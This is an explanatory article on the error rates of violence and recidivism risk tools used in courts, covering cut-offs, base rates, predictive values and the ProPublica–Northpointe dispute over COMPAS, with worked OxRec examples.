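# False-negative rates of violence and recidivism risk tools: what courts are told and what they understand

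## Risk tools in court and the four possible outcomes of a prediction

A risk tool is a structured instrument, on paper or in software, that rates how likely a person is to offend. Judges consult these ratings when deciding on bail, a sentence, or whether to commit someone to a secure institution as dangerous. Parole boards consult them before releasing a prisoner. Some tools predict any new offence (recidivism) and others predict only violence. Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) report in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* that more than 300 tools exist.

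All risk tools make two kinds of mistakes. A tool may rate someone as high risk who never offends again, and that person may lose months or years of liberty as a result. It may also rate someone as low risk who goes on to attack another person, which is called a false negative. A court that releases someone because of a low rating has reason to ask how often low ratings are wrong. Several statistics seem to answer that question, and the same tool can look reliable or poor depending on which one a report quotes.

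### Who puts a rating before the court

At bail hearings in the United States, court or county staff usually produce the rating, with no psychologist involved. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built in 2013, is used throughout Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah and in many other cities and counties, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that supports the tool's users. Staff look up nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. Software then computes how likely the person is to miss court, be arrested again before trial, or be arrested for violence. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* describes how the resulting report goes to the judge and, in most places, to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The report also suggests release conditions,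 which the judge is free to ignore.

At sentencing, the rating usually comes in the presentence report, which gives the judge the offender's background. One much-discussed example led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The trial court accepted Loomis's plea and ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, draws on the criminal file and an interview. Its risk section is a chart with one bar each for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, on a scale of one to ten. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the score compares the defendant with a similar group and does not predict his specific likelihood of reoffending. Such assessments were becoming commonplace in presentence reports by the time the *Harvard Law Review* published *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment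 on the case.

Civil commitment means detaining someone because they are judged dangerous, without a new criminal conviction. American states use it for some people with mental illness and for some sex offenders who have finished their prison terms. In these cases, an expert witness often tells the court the person's risk rating. In *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, the legal scholar Slobogin (2026) describes expert opinion about dangerousness as common at commitment and sentencing, and at some pretrial detention hearings.

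Parole boards use the same kind of risk tool as courts, and some rules make the rating final. In Louisiana, a blind 70-year-old man in a wheelchair automatically lost his eligibility for parole because of a "moderate" rating. The case comes from a ProPublica investigation, as described in InternetUA's *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

### Clinical opinion, structured judgment and actuarial tools

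Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, divide risk assessment into four steps: choosing risk factors, measuring them, combining them, and producing a final estimate. Methods differ in how many of these steps follow fixed rules.

In an unaided clinical opinion, a psychiatrist or psychologist interviews the person, reads the file and forms a view from experience. Skeem and Monahan rate this as the method with the least empirical support. The last major study of it that they cite, by Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner in 1993, found that patients whom clinicians picked out as likely to be violent committed more violence, and more serious violence, than a comparison group. The clinicians still missed many violent patients and wrongly picked out many who were not violent.

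Structured professional judgment fixes which factors the assessor considers and leaves the final rating to the assessor. The standard example, the HCR-20, lists 20 historical, clinical and risk-management factors. The assessor marks each as absent, possibly present or definitely present, but does not add up the ratings. The tool's developers think it reasonable for an assessor to call someone high risk because of a single factor. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)*, a page from the home institution of one of the tool's authors, calls the HCR-20 the most commonly used violence risk tool in the world.

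An actuarial tool uses a fixed formula to combine fixed factors into a score or a probability. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is the purest case, because its developers want the formula to replace clinical practice, with no adjustment afterwards. The PSA is also actuarial, although the judge who receives its score can weigh it against everything else in the case. Other instruments are less strictly actuarial, because a professional is asked to review the score.

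The choice among established tools seems to matter little for accuracy, despite the rivalry between their developers. Skeem and Monahan cite a meta-analysis of 28 studies, by Yang, Wong and Coid, in which nine tools, including the HCR-20 and the VRAG, predicted violence about equally well. Most of the HCR-20 studies added up the item scores, so they provide little evidence about the judgment that the method leaves to the assessor. Kroner, Mills and Morgan made four new tools by drawing items at random from four existing ones. The new tools predicted new offences as well as the originals did.

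### The cut-off

To divide people into high and low risk, someone has to choose a cut-off, the score or probability at or above which a person counts as high risk. In structured professional judgment, the assessor in effect chooses the cut-off case by case, while an actuarial tool can have it built in. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that, for new violence, the PSA adds up points from five factors, converts them to a scale and then reduces the scale to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. The terms of use in APPR (2022) require courts' staff to report the result in that form. A judge who sees no flag therefore cannot tell from the result whether the defendant scored just below the cut-off or far below it.

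Virginia wrote a cut-off score into statute. From 2006 the state screened sex offenders nearing release with the Static-99, an actuarial tool that prison psychologists scored from the file without an interview. The cut-off for a full civil commitment evaluation was 5, or 4 if the victim was under 13, and prisoners who scored below it were released at the end of their terms. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found that 76% of the 3,140 prisoners assessed up to mid-2011 fell below the cut-off. The switch from the previous tool and threshold raised the share of prisoners sent for full evaluation each year from 5–7% to 22–26%.

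One prisoner in JLARC's review had told a counsellor that he was still attracted to children and feared he could not control himself if released. The Static-99 has no item for stated intent. He scored 3, which was below the threshold, so the state had to release him. He would count as a false negative only if he reoffended, but the case shows how a fixed cutoff can exclude evidence that any assessor would want to consider. One official guessed that three to five such high-risk prisoners a year scored below the threshold.

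The legislature later loosened the rule. Under the Code of Virginia (2015), officials could also refer a prisoner with a low score if his record showed aggravating circumstances. The current text, in the Code of Virginia's *Database of prisoners convicted of sexually violent offenses*, refers only to an approved "assessment protocol", without specifying a tool or score. Since July 2018, that protocol has combined a revised Static-99 with other risk factors. Of 418 prisoners screened with release dates in 2025, 32 went on to full evaluation, according to the Virginia Department of Behavioral Health and Developmental Services (2025).

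### Four outcomes and a base rate

Once a cut-off has sorted people, and enough time has passed to see what they did, each person falls into one of four groups. The names come from medical testing, where "positive" means only that the test found what it was looking for:

- True positive: the tool rated the person high, and the person offended.
- False positive: the tool rated the person high, and the person did not offend.
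- False negative: the tool rated the person low, and the person offended.
- True negative: the tool rated the person low, and the person did not offend.

A prediction can be called false only in hindsight. If a tool gives someone a 10% chance of offending and that person stays out of trouble, the estimate may have been sound. False predictions also can't be fully counted, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The PSA's developers collected 1.5 million cases but could use only about half; in the rest, the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

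The number of people with each outcome depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of a population that offends within a given period. Slobogin's figures imply that between 5% and 20% of people reoffend violently, depending on whether the population is, for example, sex offenders or prisoners in general. The base rate also depends on the length of follow-up and the offences counted. Among prisoners released in Sweden, Fazel and colleagues estimated that 11% had a new conviction for violence within one year, 18% within two and 31% within five. When they counted any crime, the one-year figure was 44% in the group they used to test their predictions.

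### A worked example: OxRec in Sweden

Those Swedish figures come from the study that produced OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism), an actuarial tool that predicts violent reoffending after prison. Fazel and colleagues linked national registers covering 47,326 prisoners released between 2001 and 2009. They fitted a statistical model to 37,100 of them and tested it on the other 10,226, who came from different parts of the country. The model uses 14 items, including age, previous violent crime, employment and drug use disorder, to estimate the probability of a new conviction for a violent crime. "Violent" covers robbery, arson, sexual offences and threats as well as assault and homicide. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test of the tool in the Netherlands, but all the figures below are Swedish.

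For one-year predictions, the researchers counted a probability of 10% or more as "high" risk. (The public OxRec calculator sorts people into three bands by their two-year risk and reserves "high" for a risk above 50%.) The tool had rated 76% of the people who reoffended violently as high risk (its sensitivity) and 61% of those who did not as low risk (its specificity). Of the people rated high, 21% reoffended violently (the positive predictive value). Of those rated low, 95% did not (the negative predictive value).

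These percentages pin down the base rate. Call it *p*. The people whom the tool rates high are then made up of 0.76*p* who reoffend and 0.39(1 − *p*) who do not, and the first group has to be 21% of the whole:

0.76*p* / [0.76*p* + 0.39(1 − *p*)] = 0.21

The solution is *p* = 0.12. This matches the paper's raw counts, in which 931 of the 7,897 people in the one-year test (11.8%) reoffended violently. That is slightly above the 11% estimated for all the released prisoners, probably because the test left out people whose follow-up ended within the year, for instance through death or emigration, before they had reoffended violently.

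Scaled to 1,000 released prisoners, with the base rate rounded to 12%, the results are as follows.

| | Rated high | Rated low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended violently within a year | 91 (true positives) | 29 (false negatives) | 120 |
| Did not reoffend violently | 343 (false positives) | 537 (true negatives) | 880 |
| Total | 434 | 566 | 1,000 |

The 10% cut-off makes a large number of the 343 false positives inevitable, because it places people in the high group even when their predicted chance of not being violent is as high as 90%. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tool could not justify preventive detention. They recommended using it to identify people who might benefit from help that does no harm, such as treatment for addiction.

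A lower threshold would miss fewer reoffenders but flag more people who would not reoffend. Fazel and colleagues reported that moving their lowest threshold from 10% to 6% would raise sensitivity to 91% and cut specificity to 41%. They did not specify the follow-up period, but if those figures hold for one year, the same formula applied to the same 1,000 prisoners would produce 11 false negatives instead of 29, and 519 false positives instead of 343. The researchers suspected that differences in thresholds also explained why older tools had seemed to identify more reoffenders than OxRec did.

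At the 10% line, a prosecutor could tell a court that OxRec misses about a quarter (29 of 120) of the people who go on to commit violence. The defence could reply that 95% (537 of 566) of the people it rates low do not reoffend violently. Both statements are true, and the 29 people OxRec misses are the same 29 who were rated low but reoffended violently.

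## Sensitivity, specificity and the false-negative rate

A prosecutor who says that OxRec misses a quarter of violent reoffenders is quoting its false-negative rate. Three related rates appear in the same reports. Each of the four is the proportion of people with the same outcome whom the tool had rated a certain way. In the formulas below, TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives among the 1,000 released prisoners.

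| Rate | Formula | OxRec, one year, 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 91 / 120 = 76% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 29 / 120 = 24% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 537 / 880 = 61% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 343 / 880 = 39% |

Sensitivity and the false-negative rate add to 100%, as do specificity and the false-positive rate. A reader who knows to subtract can therefore work out that a tool with a sensitivity of 76% misses 24% of reoffenders. Specificity cannot be calculated from sensitivity, and one can be high while the other is low. A tool that rated everybody high risk would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

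Sensitivity and the false-negative rate both have as their denominator the 120 people who went on to commit violence. A judge at a hearing knows the defendant's rating but not the outcome, so a false-negative rate of 24% does not mean that a defendant with a low rating has a 24% chance of reoffending. *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, 2013), a guide to these statistics for researchers, describes sensitivity and specificity as retrospective because they help to establish whether someone could have predicted an event that has already happened. A clinician or a judge needs to know whether today's prediction will come true. The false-negative rate suits other decisions, such as a legislature's choice of screening tool, where it may well matter what share of later violence the tool would fail to anticipate.

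Specialists mix up the denominators too. Fazel and colleagues advised against using OxRec for screening at its two-year cut-off, citing a high false-positive rate of 37%. The rate calculated from their own counts is 30% (1,587 of the 5,331 people who did not reoffend violently). The 37% matches the positive predictive value (924 of the 2,511 people rated high).

### Why a tool has no single false-negative rate

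With a cut-off of 10% and one year of follow-up, OxRec missed 225 of 931 violent reoffenders in the Swedish test, or 24%. With a cut-off of 20% and two years, it missed 461 of 1,385, or 33%. Because both the cut-off and the follow-up period changed, these figures can't show how much either one affected the false-negative rate.

In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested OxRec on 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area in 2017–18. They first adjusted the model because the Swedish version had greatly underestimated the risk. Within one year 550 people (31%) had reoffended violently, and within two years 765 (43%) had. The false-negative rates below are 100% minus the published sensitivities, and the false-positive rates are 100% minus the published specificities.

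| Cut-off | Missed, 1 year (false-negative rate) | Wrongly flagged, 1 year (false-positive rate) | Missed, 2 years (false-negative rate) | Wrongly flagged, 2 years (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 97% | not given | not given |
| 20% | 8% | 69% | 0% | 96% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% | 7% | 73% |
| 40% | 56% | 18% | 23% | 46% |
| 50% | not given | not given | 51% | 23% |

In the one-year figures, lowering the cut-off from 30% to 20% reduces the number of missed reoffenders from about 143 to about 44 of the 550. It also raises the number of people wrongly flagged from about 500 to about 842 of the 1,220 who did not reoffend. Each extra reoffender caught therefore comes with between three and four extra false positives. Beaudry and colleagues thought this tolerable if a high rating leads only to harmless help, such as treatment. Whether it is tolerable when the rating leads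 to detention is a question of values. Someone has to answer that question to set the cut-off, and the tool has no false-negative rate until the cut-off is set.

When the cut-off stays at 30% but the follow-up is longer, the false-negative rate drops from 26% to 7%, although the tool is no better at ranking people by risk (its AUC, which measures this, is 0.71 for both periods). The rate drops because a person is more likely to offend within two years than within one, so more people exceed a fixed cut-off. Fazel and colleagues found the same pattern in Sweden when they predicted any new crime, violent or not, with a cut-off of 50%. OxRec missed 44% of those who reoffended within one year and 26% of those who did so within two. By contrast, tools like the Static-99 use a score as the cut-off, and the score does not depend on the follow-up period. A longer follow-up therefore does not change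 anyone's rating but adds late reoffenders to the count, so the false-negative rate can rise or fall.

The false-negative rate also depends on which offences count. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American news organisation ProPublica, examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of the 3,251 who were arrested for a new crime within two years, the general COMPAS score had rated 1,216 as low risk, a false-negative rate of 37%. COMPAS's separate violence score, with the same division between low and higher scores, missed 347 of the 736 people arrested for a new violent crime, or 47%. Because the score changed along with the offence, the gap doesn't measure the effect of the offence alone. Still, a lawyer who quotes "the COMPAS false-negative rate" has to say which offences it covers.

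Sensitivity and specificity require exactly two groups, and Singh objects that several leading tools have more than two. He names the VRAG, the HCR-20 and the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, another common tool, all designed to have more than one threshold. An HCR-20 assessor can rate someone as low, moderate or high risk, so a researcher who wants a false-negative rate must count the moderate-risk people with either the low-risk or the high-risk group.

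The English figures illustrate how much the treatment of a middle category can affect the false-negative rate. Suppose a prison service called a two-year risk below 30% "low", 30% to 50% "moderate", and anything above that "high". With the same predictions and outcomes, the tool would miss 7% of violent reoffenders if moderate counted as high, and 51% if it counted as low.

ProPublica had to choose a cut-off for COMPAS, which labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It counted medium scores as high because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. When ProPublica counted only 8 to 10 as high, the false-positive rate fell from 45% to 16% for Black defendants and from 23% to 5% for white defendants. The false-negative rates must have risen, because every reoffender with a medium score would now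 count as missed.

### The false omission rate

Dividing the same 29 missed reoffenders by the 566 people rated low gives the false omission rate:

FN / (FN + TN) = 29 / 566 = 5%

This is the figure that applies to a defendant with a low rating. It depends heavily on how common offending is in the population, which the next section covers.

Lawyers and journalists use the phrase "low-risk people who reoffended" for both the share of reoffenders who had a low rating (24%) and the share of people with a low rating who reoffended (5%). The phrase alone doesn't make clear which figure they mean. When someone compares two groups of defendants, using the wrong figure can exaggerate the difference between them or even reverse it, as happened in the best-known argument about any risk tool.

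### ProPublica and Northpointe

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's main article on the Broward County data, opens with two people arrested for petty theft. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 on COMPAS, a low rating. He later broke into a warehouse, stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics and went to prison for eight years, so he counts as a false negative. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record for misdemeanours, scored 8, a high rating, and had no new charges two years later.

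ProPublica's table of COMPAS results gave false-negative rates of 47.7% for white defendants and 28.0% for Black defendants, in a row labelled "Labeled Lower Risk, Yet Did Re-Offend". These are the percentages of reoffenders whom COMPAS had given low scores, which in ProPublica's published counts were 461 of the 966 white reoffenders and 532 of the 1,901 Black reoffenders. A reader could easily take the first figure to mean that almost half of the white defendants labelled lower risk went on to reoffend.

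Northpointe argued in reply that COMPAS was fair because a given label was about equally reliable for both groups. The calculation of reliability uses the same people and divides by the number given each label. In the table, "higher" means a medium or high score.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low (false-negative rate) | 461 / 966 = 48% | 532 / 1,901 = 28% |
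| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher (false-positive rate) | 349 / 1,488 = 23% | 805 / 1,795 = 45% |
| Of those rated low, share who reoffended (false omission rate) | 461 / 1,600 = 29% | 532 / 1,522 = 35% |
| Of those rated higher, share who did not reoffend | 349 / 854 = 41% | 805 / 2,174 = 37% |

The upper two rows support ProPublica's argument. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to get a higher score as white defendants who did not reoffend, and COMPAS gave low scores to a far larger share of white reoffenders than Black reoffenders. The lower two rows support Northpointe's argument. About four in ten higher scores were wrong, whatever the defendant's race. Low scores were wrong somewhat more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, which is the opposite of what the row in *Machine Bias* seems to show.

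At least one legal office read it that way. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) says that, among people with low ratings, white defendants picked up new charges much more often than Black defendants did. But in ProPublica's counts, the rates were 29% for white defendants and 35% for Black defendants. The violence score can be misread in the same way. It missed 63% of white violent reoffenders and 38% of Black ones, yet among people it rated low, 7% of white defendants and 9% of Black defendants committed a violent offence.

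*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out in its account of the dispute that neither side miscalculated. They were answering different people's questions. In its reply to the company, ProPublica quoted the view that a score might look unbiased to the person passing sentence and biased to the defendant. It also quoted the law professor Danielle Citron, who said that the point of due process is to protect people from false accusation. That is a good reason to care about the false-positive rate, which measures how often a tool wrongly flags people who would not have reoffended. A judge who sees only the score has an equally good reason to care whether it means the same thing for everyone.

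### Why both kinds of equality are impossible

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. When base rates differ like this, no imperfect tool can have both the same error rates and the same predictive values for the two groups.

In a hypothetical example, a tool rates two groups of 900 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk and 30% of those rated low risk reoffend, so the labels mean the same in each. Overall, half of group A and 40% of group B reoffend.

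| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 600, of whom 360 reoffend | 300, of whom 180 reoffend |
| Rated low | 300, of whom 90 reoffend | 600, of whom 180 reoffend |
| Base rate | 450 / 900 = 50% | 360 / 900 = 40% |
| False-negative rate | 90 / 450 = 20% | 180 / 360 = 50% |
| False-positive rate | 240 / 450 = 53% | 120 / 540 = 22% |

For the labels to mean the same thing in both groups, the group with more reoffenders must have more people rated high. As a result, fewer of its reoffenders are missed and more of its other members are rated high. This pattern looks much like ProPublica's table, even though the labels in this example mean the same thing in both groups.

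The general rule follows from the definitions. Call the base rate *p* and the positive predictive value PPV. In a group of any size, the true positives make up a share *p* × (1 − false-negative rate), and the false positives a share (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate. The ratio of false to true positives must also equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together gives:

false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false-negative rate)

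If COMPAS's overall PPV (61%) and false-negative rate (37%) applied to both Black and white defendants, the formula would still give different false-positive rates with Broward County's base rates: 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The false-positive rates would be equal only if the base rates were equal or the tool made no false positives.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that the gaps ProPublica reported for COMPAS are what one should expect when a tool free of predictive bias is applied to groups that reoffend at different rates. ProPublica covered this work in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* and treated it as support for its case that the disparity was real and built into the design of the test. Both readings are fair, because unequal false-negative rates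 can't by themselves show that a tool treats similar people differently, but the extra errors still affect the people who bear them.

Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates, which ProPublica denied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. ProPublica's original analysis also included a regression that controlled for whether each person reoffended, as well as for age, sex and earlier crimes, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely to score above "low". The regression comes closer to testing whether similar people get different scores, but it could control only for what ProPublica could see in the records, and COMPAS also uses answers from an interview.

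*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) used the Broward data to train a new model and found that white defendants and everyone else needed very different cut-offs to have the same false omission rate. Using separate cut-offs would make the rates equal, but two people with the same predicted risk could then receive different ratings because of their race.

Giving every group the same share of high ratings does not help either. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that a tool can have equal shares of high ratings and equal false-negative and false-positive rates across groups only if the base rates are equal or its ratings are no better than chance. When the error rates are equal, a group with a larger share of reoffenders will also have a larger share of high ratings, unless the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally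 often.

### Doubts about the data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting this lowered the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changed the false-negative and false-positive rates. The false-negative rate is calculated only from reoffenders and the false-positive rate only from non-reoffenders, so the extra reoffenders have little effect on either rate as long as they resemble the rest. The share of people with a given label who reoffended does change, because it is calculated from both groups. The 29% and 35% reoffending rates among low-rated defendants are therefore probably too high, while ProPublica's false-negative rates of 48% and 28% still hold.

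*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) used the same public dataset to test whether high ratings were equally reliable across groups, as Northpointe claimed. It found a statistically significant difference between Black and white defendants, so the equality is only approximate. High ratings were about as reliable for several Black subgroups as for white defendants. The differences were mostly among younger Black men, for whom a high rating was right more often than for white defendants, which is the opposite of what ProPublica's readers might expect.

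A more basic objection is that the Broward figures measure reoffending by arrests, so someone who gets a low rating, commits a crime and is never caught counts as a correct prediction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that arrest data exaggerate racial differences, and that error rates based on them are a poor guide to what would be lost by making the tools fairer. They know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, since reliable data exist only on arrests. Using causal methods, they also find that race itself raises COMPAS scores, and that models of this type make the bias in the data worse.

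*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proposes that closer surveillance of a group adds to its members' records and so raises false positives disproportionately. This is consistent with the paper's COMPAS data, in which Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants but 2.9 times the false-positive rate for violence (14.2% against 4.9%). The paper presents the comparison as an illustration and does not claim to have shown the cause.

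If Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right about arrests, the arithmetic still holds for the recorded figures, but it is a much weaker defence of COMPAS, because the proof needs unequal base rates and the true base rates might be closer than the recorded ones. Their argument does not establish that the true base rates are equal. The gap in the data that undermines Northpointe's answer also leaves the real false-negative rates of both groups unknown.

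## What a low-risk rating means when offending is rare

A Swedish prisoner with a low rating from OxRec had about a 5% chance of committing a violent crime within a year of release. That figure depends on the Swedish prison population as much as on the tool. The more violent the group, the higher the chance that someone rated low will offend, even if the tool separates offenders from non-offenders equally well.

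Like the false omission rate, the two predictive values start from the rating.

| Statistic | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | Of those rated high, the share who offend | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Negative predictive value | Of those rated low, the share who do not offend | TN / (TN + FN) |

The negative predictive value and the false omission rate add to 100%, so a negative predictive value of 95% is the same finding as a false omission rate of 5%.

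### Working from the base rate

Anyone who knows a tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate can work out all three using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in counts. The example here uses 10,000 released prisoners from a group where the base rate is 3% instead of Sweden's 12%, and keeps OxRec's sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 61%.

1. Of the 10,000, 300 reoffend violently and 9,700 do not.
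2. The tool rates 76% of the 300 high, which is 228 people, and the other 72 low.
3. It rates 61% of the 9,700 low, which is 5,917 people, and the other 3,783 high.
4. The low group therefore contains 72 + 5,917 = 5,989 people, of whom 72, or 1.2%, reoffend.

With *p* for the base rate, the same steps give these formulas:

false omission rate = *p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

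positive predictive value = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity)]

The next table keeps the sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Per 10,000 people | Base rate 3% | Base rate 12% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders rated low (false negatives) | 72 | 288 | 960 |
| Everyone rated low | 5,989 | 5,656 | 4,620 |
| False-negative rate | 24% | 24% | 24% |
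| False omission rate | 1.2% | 5.1% | 20.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.8% | 94.9% | 79.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 5.7% | 21.0% | 56.5% |

The tool misses 24% of offenders in every column. In the first column, a person rated low-risk has about a 1 in 83 chance of offending, and in the last column the chance is about 1 in 5.

The effect of a rating is more stable when expressed as odds, the number of people who offend for each one who does not. Whatever the base rate, a low rating from this tool multiplies the odds by 0.24/0.61, or about 0.4, and a high rating multiplies them by 0.76/0.39, or about 2. A person's odds after the rating still depend on the base rate in their population.

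Sensitivity and specificity may also change from one population to another, but real figures can come close to the pattern in the table. When OxRec was tested in England with a cut-off of 30%, it missed 26% of the people who reoffended violently within a year, close to the 24% it missed in Sweden. Because 31% of the English group reoffended, the published rates imply that about 17% of the people below the cut-off did so, more than three times the share in Sweden.

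### A tool that rates everyone low

Suppose an official rates all 10,000 prisoners low risk without reading their files. At a base rate of 12%, 8,800 of those ratings are correct, which is a negative predictive value of 88%. The sensitivity is zero, because the official misses all 1,200 people who reoffend. Tossing a coin for each prisoner would also give a negative predictive value of about 88%, but it would correctly flag about half of the reoffenders.

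OxRec's 95% therefore has to be compared with the 88% that anyone could achieve by rating everyone low. The negative predictive value is highest when offending is rare, but that is also when the tool adds least to it. At a base rate of 3%, rating everyone low is right 97% of the time, and the tool raises this by less than two percentage points. At a base rate of 40%, the tool raises it by 19 points, from 60% to 79%.

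A high negative predictive value is useful to a judge because it means that a defendant rated low risk probably won't offend, provided the defendant comes from a population like the one in the study. This is true even if the value is high only because few people in that population offend. The value doesn't show that the tool identified many of the people who did offend. A report that quotes it should also give the base rate, because people tend to overlook base rates when they interpret a result (base-rate neglect). If 5% of people rated low risk offend (a false omission rate of 5%), compared with 12% of the whole group, the tool has identified people with less than half the average risk. If 5% of the whole group offends, the people rated low risk are just as likely to offend as the group average.

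### Predictive values in 73 samples

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis in the medical journal *BMJ*, is the best-known summary of these figures. It covers nine common tools and almost 25,000 people, in 73 samples from 13 countries. About 24% offended during follow-up, which averaged roughly four years. In the main analysis, the researchers counted moderate ratings as high.

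| | Violence tools | Sexual offending tools | General crime tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Median base rate | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| False-negative rate | 8% | 12% | 59% |
| Median positive predictive value | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Median negative predictive value | 91% | 93% | 76% |
| Negative predictive value if everyone is rated low | 68% | 83% | 72% |

The false-negative rates are 100% minus the published sensitivities, and the last row is 100% minus the median base rate. The gap between the last two rows is each type of tool's improvement over rating everyone low. It is 23 percentage points for the violence tools and only four for the general crime tools, though comparing medians this way is rough. The violence tools were better at telling offenders from non-offenders, but the tools for sexual offending have the highest negative predictive value of the three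 because sexual reoffending was less common in the samples.

The low false-negative rate for violence comes with many false positives. With moderate ratings counted as high, the tools had a specificity of only 36%. At the median base rate, about a quarter of the people assessed were therefore rated low, and the 91% figure applies only to them. Everyone else was rated moderate or high, and in the median sample 59% of those people did not go on to commit violence. Counting moderate ratings as low instead reduced sensitivity considerably and raised specificity.

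Fazel and colleagues translated the predictive values into two numbers meant for decision-makers. The *number needed to detain* is how many people rated high a court would have to lock up to prevent one from offending:

number needed to detain = 1 / positive predictive value

For the violence tools the median was 2. The *number safely discharged*, which the researchers devised for this review, is how many people rated low an institution could release before one of them commits violence:

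number safely discharged = 1 / (1 − negative predictive value) − 1

Its median for violence was 10, which means ten people who do not offend for each one who does.

The number needed to detain and the number safely discharged both change with the base rate, as the predictive values do. At OxRec's sensitivity and specificity, raising the base rate from 3% to 40% lowers the number needed to detain from about 18 to 2 and the number safely discharged from 82 to 4. At a base rate of 3%, an official who rated everyone low could "safely discharge" 32 people for each one who offended, so this number too can be high without a tool.

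The number needed to detain also doesn't show how long people would be held. Follow-up in the violence samples averaged 39 months, so preventing one person's violence by detaining two people could mean holding both for more than three years. The calculation also treats detention as preventing the violence, when some might happen inside the institution.

Fazel and colleagues' 2012 review concluded that the tools could screen out people at low risk, but that no court should decide detention, sentence or release on a tool's result alone. The evidence supports the first conclusion for groups like those in the review, where about a third of people went on to commit violence. Where violence is much rarer, most people are at low risk before anyone assesses them, so screening adds less.

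The meaning of "high risk" also varies from place to place. Across 57 samples assessed with eight common tools, the median yearly rate of violence among people rated high was 13%, and the middle half of the samples ranged from 6.5% to 19%. As Bayes' rule predicts, the rate tended to be higher where people *not* rated high were also more violent. Each extra percentage point of violence among them went with 7% higher odds of violence in the high group. People rated high by actuarial tools had 25% lower odds of violence than people rated high by structured professional judgment, probably because the researchers' cut-offs for the actuarial tools included people at lower risk.

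### How strong a tool would have to be

When violence is rare, high-risk ratings are wrong more often than low-risk ones. In *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008), the psychiatrist Alec Buchanan calculated the VRAG's "number needed to detain", which is how many people rated high-risk would have to be detained to prevent one of them from being violent. He used a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 63%. The number was 3.5 in a survey where 17% of people reported some violence over a year, and 15 in a trial of antipsychotic drugs where 3.6% of patients committed a serious assault within six months. Raising the tool's sensitivity by a fifth would have reduced the second number only to 13.

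*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* calculates how good a tool would have to be for at least half of its high ratings to be right. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. A high rating multiplies the odds of offending by this ratio, which is about 2 for OxRec at its Swedish cut-off. For at least half of the high ratings to be right, the ratio must be at least (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is the base rate. That is 19 at a base rate of 5%, 32 at 3% and 99 at 1%. The paper takes 2–5% as the typical base rate for violent felony arrests before trial, and puts the likelihood ratios of existing tools between 2 and 6.

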